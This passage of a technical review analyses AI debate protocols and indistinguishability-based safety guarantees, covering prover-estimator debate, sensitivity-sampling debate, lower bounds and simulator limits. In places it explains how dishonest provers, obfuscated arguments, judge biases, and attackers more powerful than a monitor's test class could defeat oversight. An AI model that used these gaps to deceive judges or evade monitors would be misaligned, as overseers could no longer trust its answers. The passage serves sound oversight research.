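In each round, the proof bounds the prover's gain in two steps. First, it replaces the answers drawn from the estimator's probabilities with the correct answers. This changes the prover's average reward by less than δ, because the reward is one of the tests. Second, the rule $M$ now gives the true status of the current claim, so the reward measures only whether the prover can tell if the estimator's previous probability for that claim was too high or too low. The estimator chose that probability in the previous round, when it was indistinguishable from the truth, so the prover gains less than δ from this too.

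Each round therefore adds at most about 2δ to the reward, and the only other source of reward is the opening draw. Since the estimator's opening probability is also indistinguishable from the truth, the draw matches the prover's answer about as often as that answer is correct. Setting δ to about $\eta/(2d+1)$ keeps the total error below η, which is why the estimator's size grows with $d^2/\eta^2$.

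The theorem provides an estimator for each prover, but that estimator may fail against a different prover. Its limit also holds only on average over questions, so a prover could still win with false answers to rare questions. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer protocol that removes both restrictions for the same kind of problem.

### What changed in the definition of stability

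A limit on a dishonest prover's reward is useful only if an honest prover earns more. An honest prover can exploit the estimator's errors only if they remain large enough to find as the debate moves down through the sub-claims. This requires a stable argument, in which small errors in the sub-claims do not change the conclusion too much. If the probability of every sub-claim is within ε of the correct answer, the probability of the conclusion must be within ρε of its correct answer.

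The 2025 version applied this definition to conditional probabilities. It considered only estimators whose probability for each sub-claim stays within ε of the truth, whatever the answers to the earlier sub-claims. The July 2026 version uses marginal probabilities, which are the probabilities of each sub-claim taken alone.

The two definitions differ when errors are correlated. Suppose all three sub-claims in a majority vote are true and ε is 0.05. If the conditional probabilities are all within 0.05 of the truth, the majority fails at most about 0.7% of the time. But an estimator could pick two of the three sub-claims at random and call both false 7.5% of the time. Each sub-claim would still be called false only 5% of the time, but the majority would fail about ten times as often as before. The old definition placed no limit on the damage from such an estimator, even though an honest prover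 has to succeed against every estimator.

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) illustrated the older idea of stability with an argument in which 90% confidence in each sub-claim justifies 95% confidence in the conclusion. This is possible when errors are independent, because they can cancel out. But if all the sub-claims are false together 10% of the time, confidence in the conclusion cannot exceed 90%. The 2025 theorem assumed ρ = 1/2, so errors shrank from the sub-claims to the conclusion. But with marginal probabilities, ρ is at least 1 for any argument whose conclusion could change if enough sub-claims were false.

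Li and colleagues note that stability is equivalent to fractional block sensitivity, which measures how easily small changes to a function's inputs can change its output. The table gives ρ for several ways of combining sub-claims.

| What the conclusion requires | True sub-claims | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| A majority of 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| A majority of 99 | 99 | 1.98 |
| A majority of 99 | 66 | about 4 |
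| A majority of 99 | 50 | 50 |
| All of $q$ | $q$ | $q$ |

If a claim depends on a majority of 99 sub-claims and only 50 of them are true, it is fragile because a single error reverses the result. An argument in which every step must hold becomes more fragile as it gets longer.

The correction also undermines a result from 2025. Using the old definition, Brown-Cohen and colleagues had proved that enough independent evidence could make any efficiently checkable argument stable, by replacing each fact with a majority vote over several sources. In an argument with ten essential steps, each supported by a vote among three sources, the estimator can pick a step at random and call two of its three sources false. The conclusion then always fails, although each source is called false only one time in 15. This gives ρ = 15, compared with 10 without the extra sources.

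### Why an honest prover earns more

The completeness theorem assumes that an honest prover can correctly answer every sub-claim in its argument and that the argument is stable, with each condition holding for at least a fraction $1-\gamma$ of questions. Under these assumptions, a single prover strategy in $\mathcal{A}$ earns at least $(1-\varepsilon)\,r^{d+1}$ on average against every estimator of any size, for at least a fraction $1-2\gamma$ of questions.

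The argument is simplest with $r = 1/\rho$. Let $e_k$ be the estimator's error on the current claim when $k$ levels are left. The honest prover states the direction of the error correctly and then picks the sub-claim with the largest error, $e_{k-1}$. By stability, the answer that the rule $M$ gives is on average within $\rho e_{k-1}$ of the truth. The prover's expected reward in that round is therefore at least

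$$r^k(e_k - \rho e_{k-1}) = r^k e_k - r^{k-1} e_{k-1}.$$

When we add up the rewards, each negative term cancels the positive term from the next round. In the last round the judge gives the correct answer, so the prover earns the remaining error $e_0$ in full. The rounds together give the prover at least $r^d e_d$, where $e_d$ is the estimator's error on the original question. The opening draw adds $r^{d+1}(1-e_d)$, which brings the total to at least $r^{d+1}$. An estimator that lies about the question therefore only increases the honest prover's reward.

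Together, the two theorems imply that in every α-approximate Stackelberg equilibrium in which the prover moves first, the prover answers correctly with probability greater than $1-5\varepsilon$. The bound in the 2025 version was $1-4\varepsilon$.

To see where such a figure comes from, write $R$ for $r^{d+1}$ and suppose the prover answers a fraction $w$ of questions incorrectly. By soundness, some estimator can hold its reward to $(1-w)R + \eta$. By completeness, it could have earned about $(1-\varepsilon)R$ by being honest. Neither player is more than α from its best result, so

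$$wR \le \varepsilon R + \eta + 2\alpha + \text{losses on exceptional questions},$$

where the exceptional questions are those without a stable argument that the prover can carry out. If η, α and these losses are each below $\varepsilon R$, the right-hand side is below $5\varepsilon R$, and $w$ is below $5\varepsilon$.

This is an equilibrium-based safety claim, but it specifies how close to equilibrium training must get. For majority-of-three votes and ten levels, $R$ is $1/1.5^{11}$, or about 0.012. With ε = 0.05, α must be below about 0.0006, while the human verdict alone can change the prover's reward by as much as 1. A developer comparing average rewards would need thousands of debates, each ending in a human judgement, to distinguish an honest prover from one that always lies.

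### The size of the estimator

The bound on the estimator's size allows a concrete calculation. Suppose that every claim rests on a majority vote among three sub-claims, and that all three are true when the prover is honest. Then $q = 3$ and ρ = 1.5. Take ten levels and ε = 0.05, which promises correct answers to more than 75% of questions. The allowed error is

$$\eta = \frac{\varepsilon}{\rho^{d+1}} = \frac{0.05}{1.5^{11}} \approx 0.00058.$$

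Leaving out constants, the size is

$$\frac{q\,2^{3q}\,n\,d^2}{\eta^2} = \frac{3 \times 512 \times 100}{0.00058^2}\,n \approx 4.6 \times 10^{11}\,n.$$

The estimator may therefore need hundreds of billions of gates for each bit of the question, and each gate may call the prover. Raising the guarantee to 95% requires ε = 0.01 and makes the estimator 25 times larger. If all three sub-claims had to be true, ρ would be 3 and the estimator's size would rise to about $1.9 \times 10^{18}\,n$.

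The complete argument in this example ends in only $3^{10}$ = 59,049 final claims, so the estimator's bound is far larger than the number of claims in a full check. Each extra level multiplies the final claims by 3 and the bound by a little more than 2.25, so the bound eventually becomes the smaller of the two, at about 80 levels, when there are more than $10^{38}$ final claims. At any practical scale in this example, the protocol could save human judgements, but the theorem does not show that it saves computation.

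This is an upper bound, and a much smaller estimator might work. AISI lists whether each factor in the 2025 bound can be removed as an open problem. A claim that debate is safe at equilibrium, without such a bound, would not include the quantities needed to estimate how large an estimator debate might need.

### An estimator that nobody can construct

The procedure in the gradient-descent lemma compares the estimator's answers with the correct ones at every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues state that the procedure cannot be run, because obtaining the correct answers could take exponential time. The lemma uses it only to show that a suitable estimator of limited size exists. AISI suspects that exponential time is unavoidable in general and is looking for natural assumptions under which a faster method would work.

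A developer would have to hope that ordinary training finds such an estimator, and the only full attempt so far did not succeed. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two copies of a one-billion-parameter language model to debate questions about long reading passages, one as prover and one as estimator. A stronger language model took the place of the human judge. Guan and Hou updated the estimator in every iteration to bring its probabilities closer to the judge's verdicts, and updated the prover every fifth iteration with reinforcement learning.

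After up to 100 iterations, the estimator's accuracy still fluctuated around 60%. The prover's average reward remained mostly negative, and its behaviour had hardly changed from the original model's. Models with three and eight billion parameters showed no clear improvement either. In a sample debate with the three-billion-parameter model, the prover's sub-claims drifted from the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator's probabilities stayed near 50% even though it had access to the passage.

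Guan and Hou conclude that good incentives at equilibrium do not ensure that training will reach that equilibrium, but they warn against treating their results as a refutation of the protocol. Their estimator was the same size as the prover, whereas the theorem allows a vastly larger one. Their debates were also shallow and included no deliberately obfuscated arguments. The experiment mainly shows that small models struggle with the basic tasks of splitting claims and estimating probabilities, so it reveals little about whether a capable estimator would resist obfuscation.

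### Correct arguments that lose

The protocol's defence against obfuscated arguments also defeats some honest ones. Suppose a large number really is prime, and the prover argues for this by dividing the possible factors into ten ranges and claiming that each contains none. The estimator can insist that the number is composite and that the factor is equally likely to be in any of the ranges. Every sub-claim is true, but the estimator gives each a probability of 90%, so its error is only 0.1. Splitting a range into ten again reduces the error to 0.01, and a third split reduces it to 0.001. The honest prover has almost nothing to gain by the time the judge decides. It needs a different argument, such as a short proof of primality, and some true claims may have no alternative argument.

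In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes wrote that the protocol does not solve the examples she had used to describe the problem. She had wanted to distinguish a certain class of honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and a protocol can always be sound by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The post describes stability as a requirement for usefulness rather than safety, since a dishonest prover gets little reward whether or not its argument is stable. Both points are consistent with the theorems. A developer who trained on the protocol's rewards would not encourage false answers, but might get little useful signal on questions whose only known arguments are long chains of steps.

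Such questions may be common, since AISI expects most practical arguments to contain at least one unstable step. For example, a model may first restate a vague question in more precise terms, and a mistake there would invalidate the rest of the argument. The 2025 theorems treat these steps as known to both players, which AISI considers unrealistic for debates in ordinary language.

### Shared knowledge and human error

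In the soundness theorem, the estimator has access to the prover's strategy at every gate. A commenter on the post asked what would happen if the prover knew where a flaw was and the estimator did not. Irving replied that the setting assumes both players can use the same heuristics. In practice they might be copies of one model, and the estimator might be able to read the prover's reasoning or context. If the prover were a stronger or very different model, he expected it to find arguments that the estimator could not defend against. The relative complexity of the class therefore protects against a more capable prover only if the estimator has access to the same capabilities.

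The theorems also treat the human's final judgement as correct. Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, described a judge who always rates negative-sounding claims as improbable, a bias that a prover could write its sub-claims to exploit. The estimator would lose if it predicted the judge's mistaken verdict, because that would contradict its earlier probabilities, and it would also lose if it kept to the truth. Irving agreed that systematic bias is a serious problem, because it can make the underlying argument unsafe before the debate begins. An estimator that perfectly matches the judge's verdicts would also reproduce the judge's errors.

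## Debate guarantees that hold against any opponent

In prover-estimator debate, the estimator has to suit one particular prover, and the guarantee is an average over questions. Stronger protocols have an honest strategy that wins against any opponent, however much computing power it has, so a safety claim based on one doesn't need to specify a class of adversaries. Such protocols have existed since 2018, but the early ones required too much work from the honest side.

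### The 2018 and 2024 protocols

The main theorem in the 2018 proposal by Irving and colleagues concerns PSPACE, the set of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. For every such problem, there is a fast judge for which optimal play in a debate gives the right answer. One of their examples is counting the primes among all numbers of up to $n$ bits. The first debater, the prover, states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and the second debater, the challenger, points to that half. The prover then splits that half in the same way. After about $n$ rounds, the dispute is about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime.

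An honest challenger wins this debate against any liar, but only if it can tell which half is wrong. The best prime-counting algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly $2^{n/2}$ steps, or about $10^{15}$ for 100-bit numbers. The guarantee holds against opponents with unlimited computing power only because the honest challenger has it too.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2024) removed that requirement. The prover writes out every step of its work, the challenger points to a step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For a computation of $T$ steps, an honest debater can beat an opponent with unlimited computing power using on the order of $T \log T$ steps. The number of questions for human judges stays constant however long the argument is.

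A second version allows for disagreement among human raters. The prover states what share of raters would make each judgement, for example that three quarters would find a serious flaw in a certain study of caffeine and learning. If the challenger disputes this, the judge polls raters. The size of the poll does not depend on the length of the argument, but it grows with $K^2$, where $K$ limits how far the conclusion can move when the individual probabilities shift slightly. For $K = 1$, the protocol as written requires about 20 million ratings of the disputed step.

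If the debaters have unlimited computing power, the judge needs to read very little. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) prove that $\log_2 s + 3$ bits of the debate are enough for any question that a circuit of $s$ gates can answer. For a million gates, that is 23 bits. Twenty of them give the location of the gate that the challenger disputes, and the other three are the gate's claimed output and its two inputs. The debaters do most of the work, since one has to write out the complete argument and the other has to find the error in it.

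### Sampling in proportion to sensitivity

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a recursive protocol in which the challenger never has to find the error. One run has five steps:

1. The prover answers the original question.
2. The prover splits the current claim into $q$ sub-claims and states whether each is true. Under an agreed rule, such as a majority vote, these answers must imply the answer it has already given for the current claim. If they do not, the prover loses.
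3. The challenger calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in the stated answers. If the sensitivity exceeds a limit ρ fixed in advance, the prover loses.
4. Otherwise the challenger picks a sub-claim at random, and the debate returns to step 2 with that sub-claim.
5. After $d$ levels of splitting, a human judge decides whether the final claim is true. The prover wins if its answer matches the judge's.

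The measure in step 3 is fractional block sensitivity, the quantity equivalent to stability. Here the challenger calculates it from the prover's stated answers, so it does not need to know the true ones. Call a set of sub-claims a sensitive block if reversing all the answers in it would reverse the conclusion. The challenger assigns each sub-claim $i$ a weight $t_i \ge 0$ and solves

$$\min \sum_i t_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i \in B} t_i \ge 1 \;\text{ for every sensitive block } B.$$

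This is a linear program, an optimisation problem whose objective and constraints are all simple sums, which standard software can solve. The minimum total is the fractional block sensitivity. The challenger then picks sub-claim $i$ with probability $t_i / \sum_j t_j$.

Suppose the prover's answer to the current claim is wrong. Correcting all of its wrong answers to the sub-claims would reverse the conclusion, so those wrong answers form a sensitive block. Their weights add up to at least 1, and the weights of all the sub-claims add up to at most ρ. The challenger therefore picks a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ, wherever the errors are.

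Li and colleagues illustrate this with a claim that is true if a majority of published papers support it. If there are 99 papers, the claim is false when at most 49 support it. A prover who states that 66 support a false claim must therefore be wrong about at least 17 of them. The linear program gives each of the 66 papers a weight of 1/17, for a total weight, or sensitivity, of about 3.9. Checking one of the 66 at random exposes a wrong answer with probability at least 17/66, or about one in four. If the prover states that only 50 papers support the claim, the sensitivity is 50, which exceeds a limit of ρ = 4, so the prover loses at once.

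The weights can also differ between sub-claims. Suppose a conclusion requires claim A and at least two of claims B, C and D, and the prover states that all four are true. The program gives A a weight of 1 and the others 1/2 each, for a total of 2.5. The challenger therefore picks A 40% of the time and each of the others 20% of the time. If the requirement isn't met, it finds an error with probability at least 40%. If it picked all four equally often, it would find an error in A only 25% of the time.

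Fractional block sensitivity has a second definition, which describes the liar's side. It is the largest total weight that can be spread over the sensitive blocks if the blocks containing any given sub-claim have a combined weight of at most 1. The two definitions give the same number for the same reason that the order of play doesn't matter in von Neumann's minimax theorem. In effect, the liar hides errors and the challenger searches for them in a zero-sum game, whose value is 1/ρ when the sensitivity is exactly ρ.

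### The number of runs

A wrong answer leads to another wrong answer with probability at least $1/\rho$ at each level. A prover that answers the original question wrongly therefore loses a run of $d$ levels with probability at least $\rho^{-d}$. An honest prover that meets the protocol's conditions never loses a run, so one loss is enough to reject an answer. Li and colleagues conclude that about $\rho^d \log n$ runs are almost certain to catch a wrong answer, where $n$ is the length of the question.

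With ρ = 4 and five levels, a dishonest prover might lose only one run in 1,024. About 4,700 runs would catch it with 99% probability. If every claim rested on 99 sub-claims, the complete argument would contain about 9.5 billion final claims.

### Comparison with a class-relative guarantee

Prover-estimator debate is the natural comparison, because it handles the same kind of argument with a guarantee against a class.

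| | Li and colleagues' protocol | Prover-estimator debate |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Each question separately | Average over a distribution of questions |
| Honest play | Dominant strategy for both debaters | Stackelberg equilibrium, prover first |
| Second debater's work | A linear program at each level, over about $\rho^d \log n$ runs | A circuit of size about $q2^{3q}nd^2/\eta^2$ that can call the prover |
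| Problems covered | Those with stable arguments whose parts the prover can answer | The same |

In the July 2026 version of their paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote that they believed an average-case analysis was necessary. By October, four of the six had found the protocol in the first row, which works question by question.

A dominant strategy is best for a player whatever the other player does, whereas the estimator's strategy has to adapt to the prover. Li and colleagues expect training to reach a dominant strategy more reliably than a Stackelberg equilibrium, though they report no experiments. They use "dominant" slightly loosely, because a challenger that happened to know where the error was could win sooner by going straight to it. Random sampling still wins almost surely over enough runs.

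The difference in the amount of work is large in the earlier example, which has ten levels of majority votes among three true sub-claims. With ρ equal to 1.5, $\rho^{10}$ is about 58, so about 265 runs give a 99% chance of catching a wrong answer. In each run the prover answers 30 sub-claims and a human judges one, for a total of about 8,000 answers and 265 judgements. The complete argument has 59,049 final claims, and the bound for the estimator is hundreds of billions of gates per bit of the question. The linear program is tiny here, but it can have as many as $2^q$ constraints, so the challenger needs either a small $q$ or a rule as simple as a majority vote.

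For these problems, restricting the guarantee to a class of opponents has no advantage on any of the four points. Any argument for the restriction must therefore depend on problems that this protocol cannot handle.

### The matching lower bound

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better with the same kind of access to human judgement. They combine the challenger and the judge into one checker, which sees the whole argument, can talk freely with the prover and has unlimited computing power. It may ask $m$ questions about how a human would judge the final claims. Suppose every split in the argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ. Then for any such checker one can describe a second human, whose judgements reverse the original conclusion, such that the checker's advantage in telling the two humans apart is at most

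$$m\,\rho^{-d}.$$

A checker that is right with probability $1-\varepsilon$ in both cases needs at least $(1-2\varepsilon)\rho^d$ questions. With $\rho = 4$, $d = 5$ levels and 90% reliability ($\varepsilon = 0.1$), it needs at least 820.

The proof analyzes the same game from the liar's side. However the checker spreads its questions, at each level some sensitive block receives at most a fraction $1/\rho$ of them. After $d$ levels, some set of final claims receives at most a fraction $\rho^{-d}$ of the questions, and reversing those claims changes the conclusion. The bound applies to each particular argument, so it also rules out a protocol that is faster on easy cases.

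The lower bound is consistent with the constant number of human judgements in doubly-efficient debate, because it also counts the questions that the challenger answers by predicting the judge. In that protocol, the debaters go through all $q^d$ final claims before the judge sees one.

The bound assumes that the final claims all concern different questions and that human judgement is a black box, so the checker can ask for a judgement but cannot use knowledge of how the human reaches it. Classical results on interactive proofs, in which a powerful prover convinces a weak verifier, avoid this kind of limit by working with the code of the computation. Li and colleagues think this is implausible for human judgement, because someone would have to read the code that produces the judgement.

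Some structure in the source of answers can help even without its full code. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) design protocols with a single prover and no challenger. If the source is a low-degree polynomial (an algebraic formula of limited complexity), one query is enough. Any database can be extended to such a polynomial, but nobody knows how to do this for human judgement. Their other protocols require a conclusion that stays the same when a small fraction of the answers are wrong. Li and colleagues identify this condition as a special case of low sensitivity.

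Limiting the opponent can also reduce the number of rounds these single-prover protocols need. Chen and colleagues give a version that is secure against provers of unlimited power, in which the number of rounds grows with the depth of the computation. Their version that is secure only against polynomial-time provers needs a constant number of rounds. But limiting the opponent does not always help. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves that no efficient single-prover protocol can verify every computation that queries a random black box, even if it only has to stop cheating provers with bounded computing power.

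### The honest side and the judge

The new guarantee covers every opponent, but it requires that the honest prover can, at every level, find a split whose sensitivity is at most ρ and answer every sub-claim correctly. For example, the earlier argument that a number is prime because none of ten ranges contains a factor has a sensitivity of 10, so it loses when ρ is 4, even though every step is true.

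A harder problem arises when the truth is fragile. Suppose exactly 50 of the 99 papers support a claim, and a human can judge each paper directly. An honest prover reports 50 and loses immediately. A prover that reports 66 has lied about 16 papers, but the challenger picks one of those in only 24% of runs, so the lie usually goes undetected. A developer who rewarded single runs would train the prover to exaggerate its evidence. Running the debate many times and rejecting the answer after any loss removes this incentive, but then the prover can't win using these papers.

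The agreed rule for splitting a claim into sub-claims must also be sound. If the prover lists 99 papers and leaves out the ones that disagree, every answer about the listed papers can be correct and the conclusion still false. Li and colleagues assume that a human can easily verify whether the sub-claims settle the claim, and that the rule rejects any split that fails this check.

The guarantee against a dishonest prover also requires a challenger that follows the protocol, which is easier to ensure here than in other forms of debate. The challenger only solves a linear program and draws at random, so an ordinary computer program with no incentive to collude with the prover could fill the role. This addresses the objection by Chen and colleagues that debate needs two models of equal ability, one of them truthful.

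As in prover-estimator debate, the theorems assume the judge's answers are correct. An honest prover can work around predictable mistakes, for example by conceding a sound paper that the judge would reject, as long as enough others remain. Unpredictable mistakes are more damaging. With ρ = 4 and five levels, a liar might lose as few as one run in 1,024. If the judge wrongly rejects one true final claim in 1,000, an honest prover loses about as often as the liar, and over 4,700 runs it would almost certainly lose at least once. Real error rates may be much higher. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that devices such as jargon and extra length moved people's verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them.

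*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) proves a guarantee that allows for mistakes by the human judge. The judge questions a single model and accepts its claim only after enough checks have passed. The chance of accepting a false claim stays below a chosen level whatever strategy the model uses, provided that the developer can bound how often a check passes a false claim and how often the judge carries out a check incorrectly. More checks make false acceptance less likely, but they also give a true claim more chances to fail. If the model always answers adequately and the judge carries out each check correctly 99% of the time, the theorem guarantees only a 37% chance that a true claim passes 100 checks.

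## What remains when the attacker is stronger than the class

A guarantee against a class of tests puts no limit on what a test outside the class can do. In the earlier example of a predictor that assigns 1/2 to everyone, half the outcomes were certain to be 1 and the rest certain to be 0, but no test in the class could tell which were which. A tester who can compute the true outcome can output 1 whenever the sample matches it. Real outcomes always match and simulated ones match half the time, so this test has an advantage of 1/2. The tester may not need more computing power. If a good cipher computes the outcomes with a secret key, no efficient program without the key can distinguish them from random, but anyone with the key can predict them all.

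With no limit on the tests, the largest possible advantage equals the predictor's average distance from the true probabilities $p^*(x)$:

$$\max_{D}\,\big|\Pr[D(x,y)=1]-\Pr[D(x,\tilde y)=1]\big| = \mathbb{E}\,|p^*(x)-p(x)|.$$

To bound every attacker's advantage, a developer would therefore have to learn the true probabilities, which no efficient method can do in general.

Multicalibration allows the same problem. Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan describe it as dividing the inputs into about 1/ε groups. Within each group, unless it is very small, no function in the class can distinguish the outcomes from flips of a single biased coin. Suppose a safety monitor estimates a 10% chance of harm for every action in one group, and exactly a tenth of those actions are harmful. An attacker who can compute which actions are harmful can choose only those, and the monitor will rate each of them at 10%.

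### The regularity lemma

A guarantee's reach depends partly on how large the system is relative to the tests it must pass. *Regularity, Boosting, and Efficiently Simulating Every High-Entropy Distribution* (Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan, 2008) proves the basic result, now known as the complexity-theoretic regularity lemma. A simulator is a predictor of limited size that stands in for a truth that may be far more complicated. For any truth, any input distribution and any class of tests, some simulator fools every test in the class up to an error ε and needs only about $1/\varepsilon^2$ calls to members of the class. If the class is all circuits of size $s$, the simulator has size $O(s/\varepsilon^2)$, as for the multiaccurate predictors described earlier.

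The name comes from a result in graph theory, Szemerédi's regularity lemma, which divides any large, dense network into a few parts so that the links between them look random. The correction algorithm for multiaccuracy gives one proof of the newer lemma, and Trevisan and colleagues also give one based on a zero-sum game, in which one player picks a simulator and the other picks a test. By von Neumann's theorem, either some random mix of simulators does well against every test, or some random mix of tests catches every simulator. The second case is impossible because, given such a mix of tests, one could build a simulator that outputs 1 on the same share of inputs as the truth, choosing the inputs where the mix's average verdict is highest. No truth with that average could score higher on the mix, so the mix would not catch this simulator.

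Trevisan and colleagues stress that a simulator may be wrong on many inputs. The lemma ensures only that no member of the class can distinguish the inputs where the simulator is wrong from those where it is right. The 2009 conference version also shows that, if each input determines its outcome, no member of the class can predict outcomes with much less than half the simulator's average error. An attacker inside the class therefore cannot predict outcomes much better than the system does, but an attacker outside it can.

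### Limits on small simulators

If the usual cryptographic assumptions hold, a pseudorandom generator of fixed size can fool tests far larger than itself. Trevisan and colleagues wanted a simulator of fixed polynomial size that similarly fools tests of every polynomial size, but they gave two counterexamples showing that this is not always possible.

In the first case, the truth is just too complicated for the simulator. Suppose the simulator has at most $S$ gates, and the truth is a function drawn at random from a hash family, so that its values on any moderate number of inputs behave like independent coin flips. Any one circuit of size $S$ is so unlikely to predict this function well that, with high probability, no circuit of that size does. Yet computing the function on inputs of $n$ bits takes only about $nS$ gates, ignoring logarithmic factors. A test that computes the function matches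 every real outcome but at most 55% of the simulated ones, so its advantage is at least 0.45. For inputs of 100 bits, the test is only about a hundred times the size of the simulator.

The second counterexample concerns simulators that generate strings. An extractor turns a string with enough randomness into a nearly fair bit. Some extractors work for every sufficiently random source that a circuit of size $S$ can generate, and they are only polynomially larger than $S$. Let the real source consist of all strings for which such an extractor outputs 0. Any sufficiently random simulator of size $S$ makes the extractor output 1 about half the time, so the extractor can distinguish the simulator from the real source.

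*On the Complexity of Simulating Auxiliary Input* (Chen, Chung and Liao, 2018) proves a later bound that applies to the way researchers usually build simulators. To fake ℓ bits of leaked information about a secret with error ε, a simulator needs at least on the order of $2^\ell/\varepsilon^2$ calls to the tests. The bound assumes that the simulator uses the tests as black boxes, running them without looking inside, and that it meets one further mild restriction. For a yes-or-no outcome, ℓ is 1, so an error of 0.001 takes on the order of a million calls.

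Dwork, Lin and colleagues observed that faking one leaked bit is the same problem as building a multiaccurate predictor, so the bound applies there too. They concluded that no small predictor can fool all tests of polynomial size the way a pseudorandom generator does. Like the bound, this conclusion covers only predictors that use the tests as black boxes and, given an input, run them only on that input. Every multiaccuracy or multicalibration algorithm they knew of works this way.

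These results weaken the comparison between safety claims and encryption. Uniformly random bits are a simple target, and a generator can imitate them with little computation. A safety predictor has to imitate the truth, which may be arbitrarily complicated. In that case, an attacker only moderately larger than the predictor may be able to distinguish the predictions from the truth.

### Supersimulators

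The hash-function counterexample depends on an order of choices. The simulator's size comes first, and then someone picks a truth slightly too complicated for that size. A larger simulator could simply compute that truth. Dwork and Tankala (2026), in *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability*, show that reversing the order changes the answer. The three results differ in what may depend on what:

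- **Regularity lemma:** for every truth and every size $s$, a simulator of size $O(s/\varepsilon^2)$ fools all tests of size $s$.
- **Hash-function counterexample:** for every size $s$ there is a truth for which a test of size about $ns$ catches every simulator of size $s$.
- **Supersimulators:** for every truth, power $t$ and error ε, there is some size $s$ at which a simulator of size at most $s$ fools all tests of size $s^t$.

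In the last result, $s$ may depend on the truth but always lies in a fixed range:

$$n \;\le\; s \;\le\; n^{\,t^{\,O(1/\varepsilon^2)}}.$$

The proof adapts the correction algorithm. The new version starts with a small simulator and looks for a test that catches it, allowing tests up to the $t$-th power of the simulator's current size. If there is one, the algorithm uses it to correct the simulator. The correction makes the simulator larger, so the next round allows larger tests. Each correction still lowers the squared error by about $\varepsilon^2$, so there can be only about $1/\varepsilon^2$ of them. The simulator's size may grow from $n$ to about $n^t$, then $n^{t^2}$, and so on, but the process has to stop at a simulator that no test up to the $t$-th power of its size can catch. Dwork and Tankala note that an earlier theorem on tests with access to a predictor's code already contained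 this idea, since such tests have to be larger than the predictor they read.

For $t = 100$ and ε = 0.1, Dwork and Tankala put the upper limit of the range at $n^{10^{300}}$. The surprising part of the theorem is that this limit does not grow with the complexity of the truth. But a table listing the correct outcome for every input needs only about $2^n$ gates, and it passes every test because it is the truth. For inputs shorter than about $10^{303}$ bits, the table is smaller than the upper limit. Weakening the guarantee to $t = 2$, with the same error, does not help much. Ignoring constants, the table is still smaller for inputs up to about $10^{32}$ bits.

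The theorem therefore guarantees nothing useful about a real system. The bound is a worst case, and for some truths the process may stop early, but nobody can run it at scale because every round requires searching all circuits up to an enormous size. An error of 0.1 is also too large for most claims about harm, and a smaller error raises the bound steeply. The theorem's value is in showing that a system can in principle withstand tests much larger than itself, which was supposed to be impossible, if its developer is free to choose its size to suit the problem. If a developer trained much larger tests against a finished model and found no advantage, that would be some evidence that the model is at such a size, but the theorem does not predict which sizes those are.

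### Many samples

Other limits still hold when the attacker has more computing power than the class allows. They depend on how much the attacker can see or change, and they weaken gradually.

Suppose every test in the class has an advantage of at most ε on one output, and a test $D$ receives $k$ independent outputs. Replace the system's outputs with the reference's one at a time. At each step, fixing the other samples in $D$'s circuit turns it into a test of the one sample being replaced. Fixing them adds no gates, so if the class allows circuits of $D$'s size, it includes this one-sample test. Each replacement therefore changes the chance that $D$ outputs 1 by at most ε, and all $k$ together change it by at most $k\varepsilon$.

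With ε = 0.001, the limit is 0.1 for 100 samples. At 1,000 samples it reaches 1, which rules nothing out. The table compares the limit with the best possible test in two cases where the one-sample advantage is exactly 0.001. In the first, the system does something once in a thousand outputs that the reference never does. In the second, a feature appears in 50.1% of the system's outputs and 50% of the reference's.

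| Samples | Limit $k\varepsilon$ | Rare event | Slight imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.002 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.008 |
| 1,000 | 1 (empty) | 0.63 | 0.025 |
| 1,000,000 | empty | 1.00 | 0.68 |

A slight imbalance takes about a million samples to detect reliably, far more than the general limit of $k\varepsilon$ implies. For a rare event, the limit is nearly exact until it grows too large to rule anything out. Serious harms are usually rare, so a developer should not count on the true advantage growing more slowly than $k\varepsilon$.

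Dwork and Tankala show how far ordinary statistics can replace this worst case. For any two sources, they construct two stand-in sources, each indistinguishable from its original with error ε against tests of size $s$. The best advantage that tests of size $s$ can achieve on $k$ samples of the originals is then at most the statistical distance between $k$ samples of the stand-ins, plus $k\varepsilon$. Larger tests, of size about $sk/\varepsilon^2$ plus a polynomial in $k/\varepsilon$, can achieve that distance up to the same error. An earlier result needed size $sk/\varepsilon^6$, which is 10,000 times $sk/\varepsilon^2$ when ε = 0.1. Dwork and Tankala also use supersimulators to make the test size the same for both bounds, but that size may then be as large as $k^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}s$. All of these versions keep the $k\varepsilon$ term, so with ε = 0.001 they too guarantee nothing at 1,000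 samples.

### Attackers who change the inputs

An attacker can also change which inputs the system receives. Let $P$ be the input distribution in the claim and $Q$ the one the attacker brings about, and suppose that no input becomes more than κ times as likely: $Q(x) \le \kappa P(x)$. Let $H(x)$ be the chance that the claim's harm detector flags the system's response to $x$. If the detector flags a fraction $r$ of the reference's responses under $P$, then

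$$\sum_x Q(x)H(x) \;\le\; \kappa \sum_x P(x)H(x) \;\le\; \kappa\,(r+\varepsilon).$$

The harm rate therefore rises by at most a factor of κ. The proof uses only the cap on κ and the average harm rate, so the limit holds even if the attacker has unlimited computing power and knows exactly where the system fails.

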